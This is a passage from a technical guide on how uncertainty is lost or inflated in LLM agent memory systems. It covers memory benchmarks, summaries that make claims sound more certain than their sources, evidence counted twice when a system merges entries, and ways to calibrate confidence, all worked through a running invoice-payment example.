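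| System | Facts found | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Unconfirmed statements stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43 | 26 | 74 | 43 |
| Supermemory | 42 | 16 | 82 | 48 |
| Memobase | 15 | 5 | 94 | 19 |
| Zep | – | 47 | 52 | – |
| MemOS | 74 | 62 | 37 | 55 |
| MemReader (4 billion parameters) | 97 | 95 | 5 | – |

The last column comes closest to measuring lost uncertainty. MemOS found the most facts among the 2025 systems, but it also stored more than half of the unconfirmed statements. In a compound system, one module's guess could become a stored fact in the same way.

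Mem0 recorded every correction in Kwon's short conversations but missed about three quarters of the updates in HaluMem's long ones. Chen and colleagues attribute most of these omissions to extraction failures, because a system can't update a fact it never stored. A memory system may therefore fail to record a correction even when someone states it clearly.

Some of the HaluMem researchers work for MemTensor, which develops MemOS, so MemOS's lead over its competitors needs independent confirmation. MemReader's results show that low scores for extraction and updating are not inherent to memory systems. A system could score perfectly and still store an entry such as "limit: $50,000" if the benchmark lists that limit as the fact to store.

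### Summaries that drop qualifications

The rewriting step resembles summarisation, which researchers have studied more widely. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the source, such as a claim about patients in general when the source reported a result only for the patients in one trial. The odds of a broader conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made broader conclusions more likely.

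A memory entry can broaden a claim even when the original has no hedge to drop. For example, "The limit in the January contract was $50,000" may become "The supplier's limit is $50,000", which seems to cover later contracts too.

Newer models still change how certain a text sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to paraphrase single sentences or rewrite them for another audience. Most models raised the expressed certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4-mini compared the certainty of the two versions. Human annotators agreed only weakly with one another on these comparisons, but GPT-5.4-mini matched their average judgment better than a typical annotator did.

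Larger models reduced the problem in some cases but did not remove it. When rewriting scientific findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 percent of sentences, compared with 75 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. In tasks on whole documents, including summaries, models changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims from academic abstracts and 2 to 5 percent of the sentences from radiology reports. Belem and colleagues had validated this document-level measure less thoroughly than the sentence-level one.

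With three added instructions, including an explicit one to preserve certainty, the model changed the degree of certainty in 40 percent of paraphrases, down from 51 percent. Increases and decreases became about equally common, so the average bias almost disappeared. This does little to help someone reading a single memory entry, because opposite errors in other entries don't correct it.

### When an agent's context becomes too long

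Long runs create the same risk before anything reaches permanent memory. Once an agent's history no longer fits in the model's input, the software may replace older steps with a summary. Methods such as AUQ, which keep written doubts in the agent's context, fail if the summary leaves those doubts out.

An agent may summarise its own summaries several times. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having models paraphrase their previous output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of radiology sentences in 20 percent of cases after one round and in 40 percent after five. For scientific findings, most of the change occurred in the first round.

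The format of a note affects whether its uncertainty survives compression. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote each of 60 claims in two ways, one with the source and certainty in brackets after the claim and the other with them in labelled fields. A model then compressed each note together with several unrelated ones under a tight word limit, and a separate model judged whether the result still presented the claim as uncertain.

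| Form of the note | Doubt survived, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Doubt survived, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In brackets | 14% | 41% |
| In labelled fields | 30% | 56% |

Another test, with 60 new claims and a prediction published in advance, gave almost the same difference for Haiku. With a limit of 25 words for eight notes, Haiku stored the claim as a bare fact in 28 percent of cases with brackets and 11 percent with labelled fields. Longer notes did not help. Full sentences such as "This came from Dana. It is unconfirmed." did about as well as labelled fields, though the experiment was too small to show they were equivalent.

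The advantage was small when the word limit was loose, and even labelled fields lost the doubt in many cases. They failed more often when two sources disagreed, because both had to fit into one field. Kwon did not test a format with several source fields. A system that repeatedly shortens its context should therefore store important doubts outside the text it summarises and reinsert them afterwards.

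### Choosing what to write

| Choice | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Keeps the hedge, source and context | More text to search and read, and duplicates are harder to merge |
| Rewritten fact | Short and easy to find | Needs a check for lost hedges, sources and dates |
| One value | Simple to store and update | Loses the alternatives |
| Several weighted values | Supports later decisions of any size | Needs calibrated weights and a rule for updating them |
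| Source, date and basis | Lets someone recheck the entry | Needs more fields and a source that stays accessible |
| Nothing | Cannot become an outdated fact | The system repeats the work, and possibly the error |

Storing a remark word for word, instead of rewriting it as a fact, preserves any doubt it expressed, but the model that reads it later still has to take that doubt into account. In Kwon's control condition, which kept casual remarks unchanged, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated them with caution, and the other four models still acted on them. A developer can store both versions, search with the short fact, and load the original before an important decision.

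A better extraction prompt also helps. Kwon instructed the extraction model to keep any hedge or attribution and never turn a tentative claim into a settled one. For hedged hearsay, the rate of wrong grants fell from 0.45 to 0.10, while the rate of requests passed to a person rose from 0.35 to 0.70. The model still recorded confident statements as confident, so the agent could act on them.

The system can compare each new entry with its source before saving it. FACTWASH mainly uses word lists to detect missing hedges, names, dates and conditions. On 44 real entries, it caught 95 percent of the faulty ones, but about a quarter of its flags were false alarms. It works less well on unfamiliar phrasing. On independently annotated text, its lists recognised only 66 percent of hedges and 49 percent of attributions.

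The check's usefulness depends on the source material. Kwon found that lost hedges, names or dates accounted for 55 percent of the faulty entries from conversational hearsay, but only 7 percent of those from business email. The other faulty email entries contained information that the source did not support, a fault that FACTWASH's main checks cannot detect.

*One value or several.* For the invoice, the assistant could ask an employee which limit is correct before writing the entry, or it could store both limits and ask later. Suppose it has 100 such contracts, each check costs $10, and only 30 of the suppliers ever send an invoice between $5,000 and $50,000. Checking every contract immediately costs $1,000. Storing both limits and checking each contract only when its first affected invoice arrives costs $300, and the employee's answer then replaces the two weights. Postponing works only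 if the employee can use the entry to find the right page of the contract.

An uncertain conclusion can be stored with its source, date and basis. Models may ignore a named source when they make a decision, but software and people can still use it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that an agent should treat its own observations differently from the claims of an untrusted agent, which requires a record of where each memory came from. *Epistemic Memory* (2025) proposes storing the conditions under which knowledge remains justified. For a payment limit, one condition is that nobody has amended the contract.

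A system can leave an uncertain conclusion out of memory, and leaving information out can improve answers. In a small test, *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered a memory 10 correct facts and 40 distracting items. When the memory stored everything, the language model answered 13 percent of questions correctly. When a filter based on the reputation of each item's source let in only 12 to 14 items, including all 10 correct facts, accuracy rose to 100 percent. This kind of filter would not help with the payment limit, because the contract is a reputable source and the doubt comes from the scan. If the company will probably never hear from the supplier again, storing only a link to the contract is reasonable.

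### The payment limit as a bad entry and a good one

A bad entry for the example is:

> The supplier's payment limit is $50,000 (unverified).

The label may have no effect, a later summary may delete it, and the entry gives no way to find the contract or the alternative limit. A better entry includes the information in the handoff record, plus dates and conditions for rechecking. The dates and page number here are invented.

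| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement | The payment limit in this contract is either $50,000 or $5,000. Nobody has checked which. |
| Values and weights | $50,000: 0.80; $5,000: 0.20; any other amount: 0.00 |
| Source | Payment clause on page 7 of the contract signed on 12 January 2026, with a link to the image |
| Basis | 50 sampled readings of one blurred scan, corrected against 400 contracts with known limits |
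| Date of reading | 4 May 2026 |
| Last confirmed by a person | Never |
| Check again if | An invoice falls between the two limits, or the company receives a clearer copy or an amendment |

The statement puts the doubt in the claim itself, where Kwon's results suggest models are more likely to act on it. The orchestration code can use the weights to calculate the same confidence of 0.77 for a new $30,000 invoice as for the earlier $20,000 one, whereas a reasoner that receives only the bad entry may report 0.95. The basis field protects against counting evidence twice. If the extractor rereads the same scan next month and finds $50,000, the software can detect that this is not independent confirmation.

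Labelled fields also make the entry easier to check. Kwon describes simple rules, such as rejecting an entry with an empty source field if the original text names a speaker. Software can apply these rules without recognising every way of expressing doubt.

The good entry takes perhaps 150 tokens, and the bad one about ten. The system can use fewer tokens by giving the language model only the statement and leaving the other fields to the code. It can also reserve the full format for values that control payments or other actions that are hard to reverse. If a manager later claims that the limit is $60,000, the system should add that value with its own source and date, so that readers can see that the manager and the contract disagree.

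## How to read stored beliefs back and update them

In November 2026, a $30,000 invoice arrives from the supplier whose payment limit the assistant stored in May. The entry gives a limit of $50,000 a weight of 0.8 and a limit of $5,000 a weight of 0.2. Both weights were calibrated in May, but the company may have signed an amendment since. The assistant may also have stored a restatement of its own entry as new evidence, or several agents may have read the entry and agreed with one another. Any of these can make the stored confidence misleading, even though the original entry was correct.

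### How a stored figure ages

Suppose the company amends 2 percent of its supplier contracts each month. The probability that a contract is still unamended after t months is then 0.98ᵗ. Without an amendment, "pay" is right with probability 0.77, as before. After an amendment, the old weights no longer apply. If half of all amended limits would cover $30,000, "pay" is right with probability 0.5. The confidence after t months is

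0.98ᵗ × 0.77 + (1 − 0.98ᵗ) × 0.5,

which gives 0.74 after six months, 0.71 after a year and 0.63 after three years.

As the entry ages, the confidence approaches 0.5, the figure for amended contracts in general. A simpler rule that multiplies the stored confidence by 0.98 every month would bring it toward zero, as if the entry's age were evidence that the company must refuse.

How quickly a stored entry becomes less certain depends on what it is about. "The contract signed in January states a limit of $50,000" stays equally certain over time, because an amendment leaves the old document unchanged. Only the claim that this limit still applies becomes less certain. An account number may stay valid for years, while a contract with an expiry date becomes invalid on a known day. A developer can estimate how quickly each kind of entry goes out of date by counting past changes in the company's records.

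### When news makes an old entry wrong

A decay rate describes the average contract. Specific news, such as an email about a new agreement, should change the entry at once, but language models often fail to connect the news to the entry. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with news that contradicts a stored fact without mentioning it. In one example, a user who cycles to work later reports a broken leg. The assistant should stop suggesting cycling routes, even though the user never mentioned giving up cycling.

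The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half, the news concerns the same attribute as the stored fact, such as the user's home city. In the other half, it concerns a different attribute that affects the stored fact, as with the broken leg. Each scenario includes a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, a question that wrongly assumes it does, and an ordinary request that depends on it. The table shows the percentage of correct responses, averaged over both halves.

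| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 14.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

The models date from March 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The drop between the first two columns matters for the invoice system because employees often include assumptions in their requests. Someone who writes "The limit is $50,000, so please pay this" is less likely to trigger a check than someone who asks whether the limit still applies.

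A system can retrieve new information and still answer incorrectly. LightMem, a memory product, retrieved it for 77.5 percent of the questions with a false assumption but answered 99 percent of those incorrectly. The problem began when LightMem stored the new information. It retrieved three existing entries for comparison, which included the outdated entry in 60.5 percent of cases, but it identified only 3.3 percent of these outdated entries as needing an update. Both versions then remained in memory with nothing to indicate which was current.

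CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, makes this decision when it writes to memory. When new information arrives, a language model checks related entries, including those about other attributes, and keeps each one, marks it stale, replaces it or marks the current value unknown. The last option suits an email that mentions a new agreement but not the new limit. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, but the combination still scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests. Chao and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the method, so the result needs independent confirmation.

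Marking an entry stale is better than deleting it, because an auditor may later ask which limit applied in May. *PACMI* (2026) proposes another method for invalidating memories, and its scoring allows an answer to use an outdated memory as evidence about the past but not to present it as current.

### What a memory must reveal about its entries

An agent that finds only the old entry may never look for its replacement. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, studied what information a memory has to expose so that an agent can tell, before retrieving anything, that the memory holds a fact the agent must no longer use.

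In Mullick and Tüzün's scheme, a record is active, superseded by a newer value, retracted or expired. The agent sees only a summary, which counts the records in each state and lists attribute names, such as "payment_limit", without their values. Mullick and Tüzün asked each of 148 questions about three versions of a store: one with a valid fact, one with a fact that was no longer usable, and one with no relevant fact. Because the question stayed the same, the agent could not infer the version from its wording.

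The table shows the AUROC for detecting the unusable fact. The name lookup uses the cosine similarity between the question and the listed names instead of a language model's judgment.

| Reader | Names listed for superseded records only | Names listed for all inactive records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Name lookup | 0.77 | 0.88 |

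Listing more names helped every reader, and the simple lookup did almost as well as the best model. But the lists averaged only 2.6 names. When Mullick and Tüzün padded them to 60 names, the lookup's AUROC on superseded facts fell by 0.18, while those of GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol fell by only 0.06 to 0.07.

The memory products examined omit or misstate some of this information. When the models used the metadata that one product, FR-Bank, actually writes, Claude Haiku 4.5's score on another set of questions fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 0.73 to 0.60. FR-Bank also hides inactive records from searches by default, which can hide the evidence that someone cancelled a plan. With this setting, it passed only 5 percent of the questions about retracted plans in its published evaluation.

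An expired record may still be labelled "active", because it expires when a date passes, not when someone edits it. Software should compare the expiry date with today's date whenever it reads the record. Mullick and Tüzün used synthetic stores and measured only whether an agent could detect the problem, not whether its answers improved. The invoice system could apply the idea by adding a line that lists "payment_limit" among the superseded attributes, which takes only a few tokens.

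### BeliefMem: several conclusions with probabilities

Status labels work when one value has clearly replaced another. When the evidence leaves several values possible, the memory needs to keep them all and update their weights. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BeliefMem, a system that does this to prevent a loop in which an agent stores "API X failed" after a temporary fault, then avoids the API and so never collects the evidence that would correct the entry.

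BeliefMem stores candidate conclusions for each attribute and handles them in four ways.

1. *Add.* For a new conclusion, a language model estimates how strongly the observation supports it. BeliefMem stores this figure as the conclusion's probability after forcing it into the range from 0.7 to 0.9.
2. *Merge.* If an observation supports a stored conclusion, BeliefMem raises its probability from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), where Δ is the strength of the new evidence. It caps the result at 0.99.
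3. *Contradiction.* If an observation supports a different conclusion about the same attribute, the existing conclusion's probability drops to 0.25. BeliefMem archives the earlier value.
4. *Retrieval.* The agent receives up to four candidates per attribute with their probabilities. Older entries rank lower in searches, but their probabilities stay the same.

Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on LoCoMo, which asks questions about long conversations, and on the household tasks of ALFWorld. With GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, BeliefMem reached an average F1 of 42.4, compared with 35.2 for Mem0 in their own test and 41.0 in Mem0's published results. On ALFWorld, with half of the available memory data, it completed 59.9 percent of tasks, compared with 54.0 percent for the best competing method and 22.4 percent for an agent without memory. BeliefMem completed 16 more of the 274 tasks than the best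 competing method, a difference that could be partly due to chance.

An ablation separates the effect of keeping alternatives from that of showing their probabilities.

| What the agent received | LoCoMo, F1 | ALFWorld, success |
|---|---|---|
| Only the most likely conclusion | 22.6 | 28.7% |
| All candidates, without probabilities | 28.5 | 51.8% |
| All candidates, with probabilities | 42.4 | 59.9% |

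On ALFWorld, most of BeliefMem's gain comes from storing alternative conclusions, while on LoCoMo most comes from the probabilities. However, the single-conclusion version scores far below Mem0 on both benchmarks, and Mem0 also stores single conclusions. Removing the alternatives may have damaged BeliefMem in other ways, so the ablation probably overstates the benefit of storing them.

BeliefMem can also recover from wrong entries. Liao and colleagues selected 102 badly misleading entries and updated each one ten times, using both correct and misleading observations. The correct conclusion overtook the wrong one almost twice as often as in a memory that stores a single conclusion per entry.

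Its numbers are still unsuitable for calculating whether to pay an invoice. Suppose one scan supports a limit of 50,000 with strength 0.8, and a later, fainter scan supports 5,000 with strength 0.2. Under the rules above, 50,000 drops to 0.25 and 5,000 enters at 0.7. The weaker evidence gets the higher score because it came last. The candidates' probabilities also don't have to add up to 1. Liao and colleagues describe the stored values as confidence scores for ranking and updating, not as calibrated probabilities.

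### Does a belief help more than a record?

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares a memory of past observations with an explicit belief about what remains possible. The agents had to find objects in simulated homes and laboratories. When an agent looked up an object it had not yet seen, the memory version returned only that the object had not been observed, while the belief version listed the places where it might be, with probabilities. For example, if an object is equally likely to be in any of four cupboards and the agent finds the first one empty, the belief assigns each of the other three a probability of one third.

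With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, the belief version consistently earned more reward in the same number of steps. Part of this advantage probably comes from extra knowledge of the game rather than from the treatment of uncertainty, because Kumar and colleagues built the beliefs by hand from the game's rules, which exclude some places for each object. In one task, these rules helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 find an egg in a rubbish bin after it had failed without them.

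In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues tested what probabilities add to a list of possibilities. They made some hiding places much more likely than others, then gave agents the possible places with or without their probabilities. Both groups completed about the same share of tasks by the end, but the agents with probabilities needed fewer steps. The invoice system could similarly use a list of possible limits to identify what needs checking, and good probability estimates to decide what to check first.

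The beliefs in this study were accurate by design and covered only one episode. A memory that lasts for months also has to update its beliefs correctly, which is difficult when the same evidence appears again in different words.

### One observation counted several times

BeliefMem's merge rule, noisy-OR, assumes that each observation either establishes a conclusion or contributes nothing. If one observation establishes it with probability p and another, independent one with probability Δ, both fail with probability (1 − p)(1 − Δ). At least one therefore establishes it with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ).

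Now suppose an agent stores a conclusion with probability 0.6. In the next run, it reads the entry, repeats the conclusion in its answer, and stores the answer as an observation with strength 0.6. Doing this twice gives

1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.84 and 1 − (0.16 × 0.4) = 0.936.

The agent has learned nothing, but its remaining doubt has fallen from 0.4 to 0.064. After five restatements, the belief reaches BeliefMem's cap of 0.99.

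If the payment limit's weight of 0.8 went through the same process, two restatements would raise it to the cap, and the calculated confidence in "pay" would rise from 0.77 to 0.94. If we ignore ageing, 23 of every 100 such payments would still be wrong, because no one has reread the contract.

Replacing noisy-OR with Bayes' rule would slow this growth but not prevent it. If both answers start out equally likely, evidence that gives a conclusion a probability of 0.6 gives it odds of 3:2. Counting that evidence three times gives odds of 27:8, or a probability of 0.77. Noisy-OR has a second problem because it can only raise a belief. Even evidence that makes a limit of 50,000 unlikely, with a strength of 0.3, would raise its weight from 0.8 to 0.86.

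Liao and colleagues store references to the evidence behind each entry, so software could recognise a repeated source. However, they describe no rule for discounting repeated evidence, and their experiments don't test for the problem. On ALFWorld, they built the memory once from expert runs before the evaluation began, and on LoCoMo it comes from fixed conversations, so the agents' own answers could not return as evidence.

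### Older remedies from sensor fusion

Engineers who combine measurements from several sensors or robots have long faced the same problem. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) cites a 1996 paper on combining estimates when the correlation between their errors is unknown. The simplest remedy is to record where each piece of information came from, as the basis field does in the payment limit's entry.

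A related remedy is to pass on only new information. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that sensors exchange the difference between a measurement and its prediction, instead of their full updated estimates, because the differences are closer to independent. For example, the supplier's small past invoices favoured a limit of 5,000 over 50,000 by a factor of five, which lowered the weight of 50,000 from 0.8 to 0.44. The assistant should store the factor of five with its source. If it stores only the 0.44, a later run may combine that with the original 0.8 or apply the same invoices again.

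When the origins are unknown, engineers can use covariance intersection. For two estimates of one number with variances V₁ and V₂, the method calculates a combined variance V from

1/V = ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂,

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. For independent estimates, the standard formula is 1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example in which both variances are 1. The standard formula reduces the combined variance to 0.5, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1, since the two estimates may contain the same information.

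A similar method for probabilities is to average the log-odds instead of adding them. Two entries of 0.6 then combine to 0.6, however often the system repeats the step. But agreement between independent sources doesn't raise the probability either. If two people independently read separate copies of the contract, and each is 80 percent sure the limit is 50,000, averaging leaves the probability at 0.8. If both limits were equally likely beforehand, treating the readings as independent would correctly raise it to 0.94. Tracking origins is therefore better where possible, and averaging is a fallback for entries whose history is missing.

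### Several agents reading one entry

Suppose a purchasing agent, a budget agent and a payment agent all read "limit: 50,000" from a shared memory and approve an invoice. A coordinator that treats their approvals as three independent judgments, each 77 percent reliable, calculates odds of (0.77/0.23)³, or about 38:1, which is a confidence of 0.97. If all three agents apply the same rule to the same entry, they will always agree, so the second and third approvals add no information. About 23 in 100 payments will then be wrong, instead of the roughly 3 in 100 implied by the coordinator's confidence.

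As with several readings of one contract, the agents' individual confidences don't show how often their errors coincide. A useful test is whether the agents would have disagreed if the entry had been wrong. An agent that read a clean copy of the contract might have disagreed, but one that reread the same blurred scan may have repeated the original mistake.

The problem gets worse if the agents store their approvals or exchange them. *State Estimation* (2026) describes such circular reasoning among robots that repeatedly combine one another's estimates as if they were independent. Suppose two robots independently measure the same position, each with a variance of 1. They then take turns sending each other their current estimates, and the receiver combines each one with its own. After six messages, the latest estimate has a calculated variance of 1/21, although the lowest variance obtainable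 from the two original measurements is 1/2.

Shared entries also make corrections harder. If an employee corrects the limit to $5,000, the three stored approvals remain until someone finds them. Each approval should therefore link to the entry it used, so that the system can mark all three for review when someone corrects the limit.

### Stored solutions that spread errors

A memory can also hold past solutions, which agents use as examples for new tasks. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored solution is right, but it causes the agent to repeat old mistakes, which it may then store as further examples.

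The three agents tested were all based on GPT-4o-mini, and each began with 100 to 180 stored examples. The first writes code to query hospital records, the second plans a car's path, and the third identifies network attacks. The table shows the percentage of tasks they completed correctly.

| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
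| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every run did worse than storing none, even though it left the hospital agent with more than 2,400 examples instead of 100. Having a language model select which runs to store helped the hospital agent, but the driving agent would have done better with just its original examples. The last row is an upper limit for most companies because it requires knowing the correct answer to every task.

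To measure how errors spread, Xiong and colleagues replaced the driving agent's stored outputs with correct ones but let it retrieve the same examples. Performance improved immediately, so the errors in the examples had been hurting it. When the agent stored every run, or only those a language model had approved, the performance gap between the original and corrected versions widened over time. When it stored only runs that matched the known answer, the gap eventually closed.

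Some systems condense past runs into general rules. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error in such a rule can persist even after the rule is deleted, because the rule has already influenced later runs and the system derives a similar rule from them. The paper's alternative stores only the runs and their outcomes, and derives guidance from them as each new task arises. The paper reports that this design had the highest overall success and used the fewest language model calls on average among those compared.

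### Thresholds and examples chosen by earlier confidence

A confidence figure that no one stores can still influence later runs through the thresholds and examples it helped determine. Xia and colleagues call this "cross-run adaptation".

Suppose the invoice system sends a contract to an employee if the extractor's confidence is below 0.9. Of 1,000 contracts, the employee checks and corrects 400. The extractor has misread 30 of the other 600. The system then saves all 1,000 readings as examples for the next version of the extractor. The 30 errors are probably similar, because the extractor was confident in all of them, so the new version may learn to misread this type of contract even more confidently.

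The threshold can drift too. Nobody checks the contracts above it, so the system records few errors there, and a developer who treats that as a reason to lower the threshold will keep lowering it. Lowering it to 0.8, for example, sends fewer contracts to the employee and produces fewer corrections. Checking a random 10 percent of the accepted contracts would break this loop. For the 600 contracts, that means 60 checks, which would find about 3 errors and reveal an error rate of around 5 percent.

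Xiong and colleagues' deletion experiments show how a flawed evaluator can damage the memory that later runs use. They removed stored examples that an evaluator judged to have led to poor results in earlier tasks. This raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3 to 67.7 percent when the evaluator knew the correct answers, but lowered it from 60.7 to 53.1 percent when the evaluator was a language model.

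### Why a test of one run misses the loop

A typical test starts with an empty or fixed memory, runs the system on one task and compares its confidence with the result. The invoice system would pass, because it reports 0.77 and is right 77 percent of the time. By the third run, after two restatements, it reports 0.94 but is still right only 77 percent of the time. A test that resets the memory after each task misses this overconfidence, because it doesn't appear in the first run.

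In *Beyond Heuristics*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that the harm from storing an entry may appear only after many interactions, when it may be too late to correct it. Their framework is theoretical and they ran no experiments, but Xiong and colleagues observed such delays. In Xiong's work, the driving agent with the strictest selection trailed the version with corrected examples for about 2,000 runs before overtaking it, so a short test would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

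The loop appears only if a later task reads what an earlier one wrote, as when several invoices from the same supplier arrive in sequence. Testing many unrelated tasks therefore doesn't reveal it either.

### Reading an entry before using it

When a module reads a stored entry, the orchestration code can check it in the following order. The example is the $30,000 invoice in November.

1. *Age.* Find out when someone last confirmed the entry, whether a newer one has replaced it, and how often this kind of fact changes. Nobody has confirmed the limit since the assistant read it in May, so six months of ageing lower the confidence in "pay" from 0.77 to 0.74.
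2. *Origin.* Follow the entry to the observation behind it. If it cites only another entry, continue until you reach a document, a measurement or a person. The payment limit comes from one blurred scan.
3. *Independence.* Compare its origin with those of the other evidence. Suppose the memory also contains a note from July saying "limit: $50,000, confidence 0.9". If the note came from the May entry, ignore it. If an employee read a clean copy of the contract in July, it is new evidence. If its origin is unknown, don't let it raise the confidence.
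4. *Reliance.* Remove the entry and see whether the decision would change. If it would, and no independent evidence supports the entry, return to the source before doing anything that is hard to reverse.

In the last step, the payment depends entirely on the May entry. If correcting a wrong payment costs $500, as in the earlier example, paying at a confidence of 0.74 has an expected loss of about $130. Asking an employee to read the contract costs $10, so the assistant should ask.

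The assistant should then store the employee's answer with its date and source, and mark the two old weights as superseded. It should not store the payment decision as further evidence about the limit, because the decision depends on the employee's answer and adds no new information.

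## How to test system-level confidence and set a threshold on it

Suppose an operator lets the invoice system pay whenever its reported confidence is at least 0.9. On 1,000 invoices like the $20,000 one, the system reports 0.95 every time, so the operator expects 50 wrong payments. It makes 230, because the reported figure leaves out the extractor's uncertainty about the limit. Bad luck can't explain the difference, since a true error rate of 5 percent would rarely produce fewer than 36 or more than 64 wrong payments.

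The operator could have discovered this before launch by testing complete runs with known outcomes.

### Five tests in order

The whole-run test comes first because it shows whether there is a problem. The other four help to find the module that causes it.

| Test | Measure | What failure looks like | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. *Whole runs.* Compare final confidence with final correctness. | Average confidence minus the share of right decisions; Brier score; AUROC | The system reports 0.95 and is right 77% of the time | The system as a whole |
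| 2. *Varied uncertainty.* Keep the limit at 50,000 and change only the weight sent with it. | Change in final confidence and decision | The system reports 0.95 whatever the weight | The receiving module, or the handoff if the weight never arrives |
| 3. *Planted error.* Replace a correct limit of 5,000 with 50,000. | Fall in final confidence compared with the untouched run | Confidence stays the same | The first later module that had evidence against the false limit |
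| 4. *Memory on and off.* Process a series of invoices with stored memory, then again with an empty memory each time. | Gap between confidence and accuracy, session by session | The gap grows only with memory on | The rules for writing, merging and ageing entries |
| 5. *Changed module.* Replace one module and repeat the earlier tests on the same cases. | Change in the gap, and in errors above the threshold | Accuracy rises, but so do errors above the threshold | The new module's confidence scores, or a module calibrated on the old one's output |

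Testing whole runs requires the outcome of every case, including those that a payment rule would have stopped. Lin and colleagues therefore advise switching off any rule that acts on the confidence, or correcting for the cases it removes. The invoice system can record its decisions without sending money while an employee works out the right answers. To locate the cause of a failure, the tester can give the reasoner the correct limits and repeat the test. If the gap between confidence and accuracy closes, the missing uncertainty comes from the extractor or is lost at the handoff. If a gap remains, the reasoner's own confidence is wrong.

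The tester can vary the uncertainty about the payment limit and calculate in advance how confident the system should be. If the weight on a limit of $50,000 is 0.99, 0.8 or 0.51, with the remainder on $5,000, confidence in paying $20,000 should be 0.94, 0.77 or 0.51 respectively. Confidence in paying the $3,000 invoice should stay at 0.95, because $3,000 is below both limits. If it falls too, the system is applying a fixed discount to its confidence.

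*Planted error.* If the tester plants the false limit with a weight of 0.99, confidence can fall only if a later module has other evidence, such as the contract itself. To test the extractor as well, the tester can blur a digit in the scan of a contract with a known limit. If the extractor then outputs the wrong limit with a weight of 0.99, the problem starts in the extractor. In some runs, the tester should replace the limit with an identical value to check that the replacement itself has no effect.

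The series used to compare the system with memory on and off should contain several invoices from each supplier, in date order, and a few contract amendments. In the earlier example, restating a stored entry raised the confidence from 0.77 to 0.94 by the third run, while accuracy stayed at 77 percent. With an empty memory, the confidence would stay at 0.77. The point at which a gap between confidence and accuracy appears indicates its cause. If the gap exists the first time the system reads an entry, the system probably dropped the uncertainty when it wrote the entry. If the gap grows with each reading, the merging rule is counting evidence twice. If it appears after an amendment, the system is failing to age or replace entries.

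Improving one module can make a calibrated system overconfident, even if no other module changes. Suppose a new extractor reads 85 percent of limits correctly instead of 80, but gives every reading a weight of 0.99. A reasoner that uses these weights correctly will report a confidence of 0.94 but be right about 81 percent of the time, which makes the system overconfident by about 0.13. Xia and colleagues point out that evidence for decisions such as whether to release a system depends more on scope, traceability and coverage than on calibration alone. The test record should therefore name the version of every module, the mix of contracts and the state of the memory.

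### Why one score for the whole run is too late

Lin and colleagues measured confidence during runs as well as at the end. At every step, an agent stated how likely its final answer was to be right. They paired each statement with the run's outcome and calculated the expected calibration error over all the pairs, which they call the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error. It requires only final outcomes, so nobody has to label individual steps.

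In one task, the agent answered 300 HotpotQA questions by searching supplied articles, taking at most six steps per question. The other task was ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps. The table compares the agent's stated chance of success with three alternatives. Each cell gives the calibration error, followed by the AUROC.

| Confidence estimate | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B |
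|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.125 / 0.591 | 0.209 / 0.533 | 0.650 / 0.293 |
| The same, recalibrated on known outcomes | 0.028 / 0.588 | 0.008 / 0.549 | under 0.001 / 0.498 |
| Product of the confidences in single steps | 0.084 / 0.630 | 0.193 / 0.732 | 0.093 / 0.662 |
| Number of steps taken so far | 0.046 / 0.562 | 0.021 / 0.755 | 0.009 / 0.768 |

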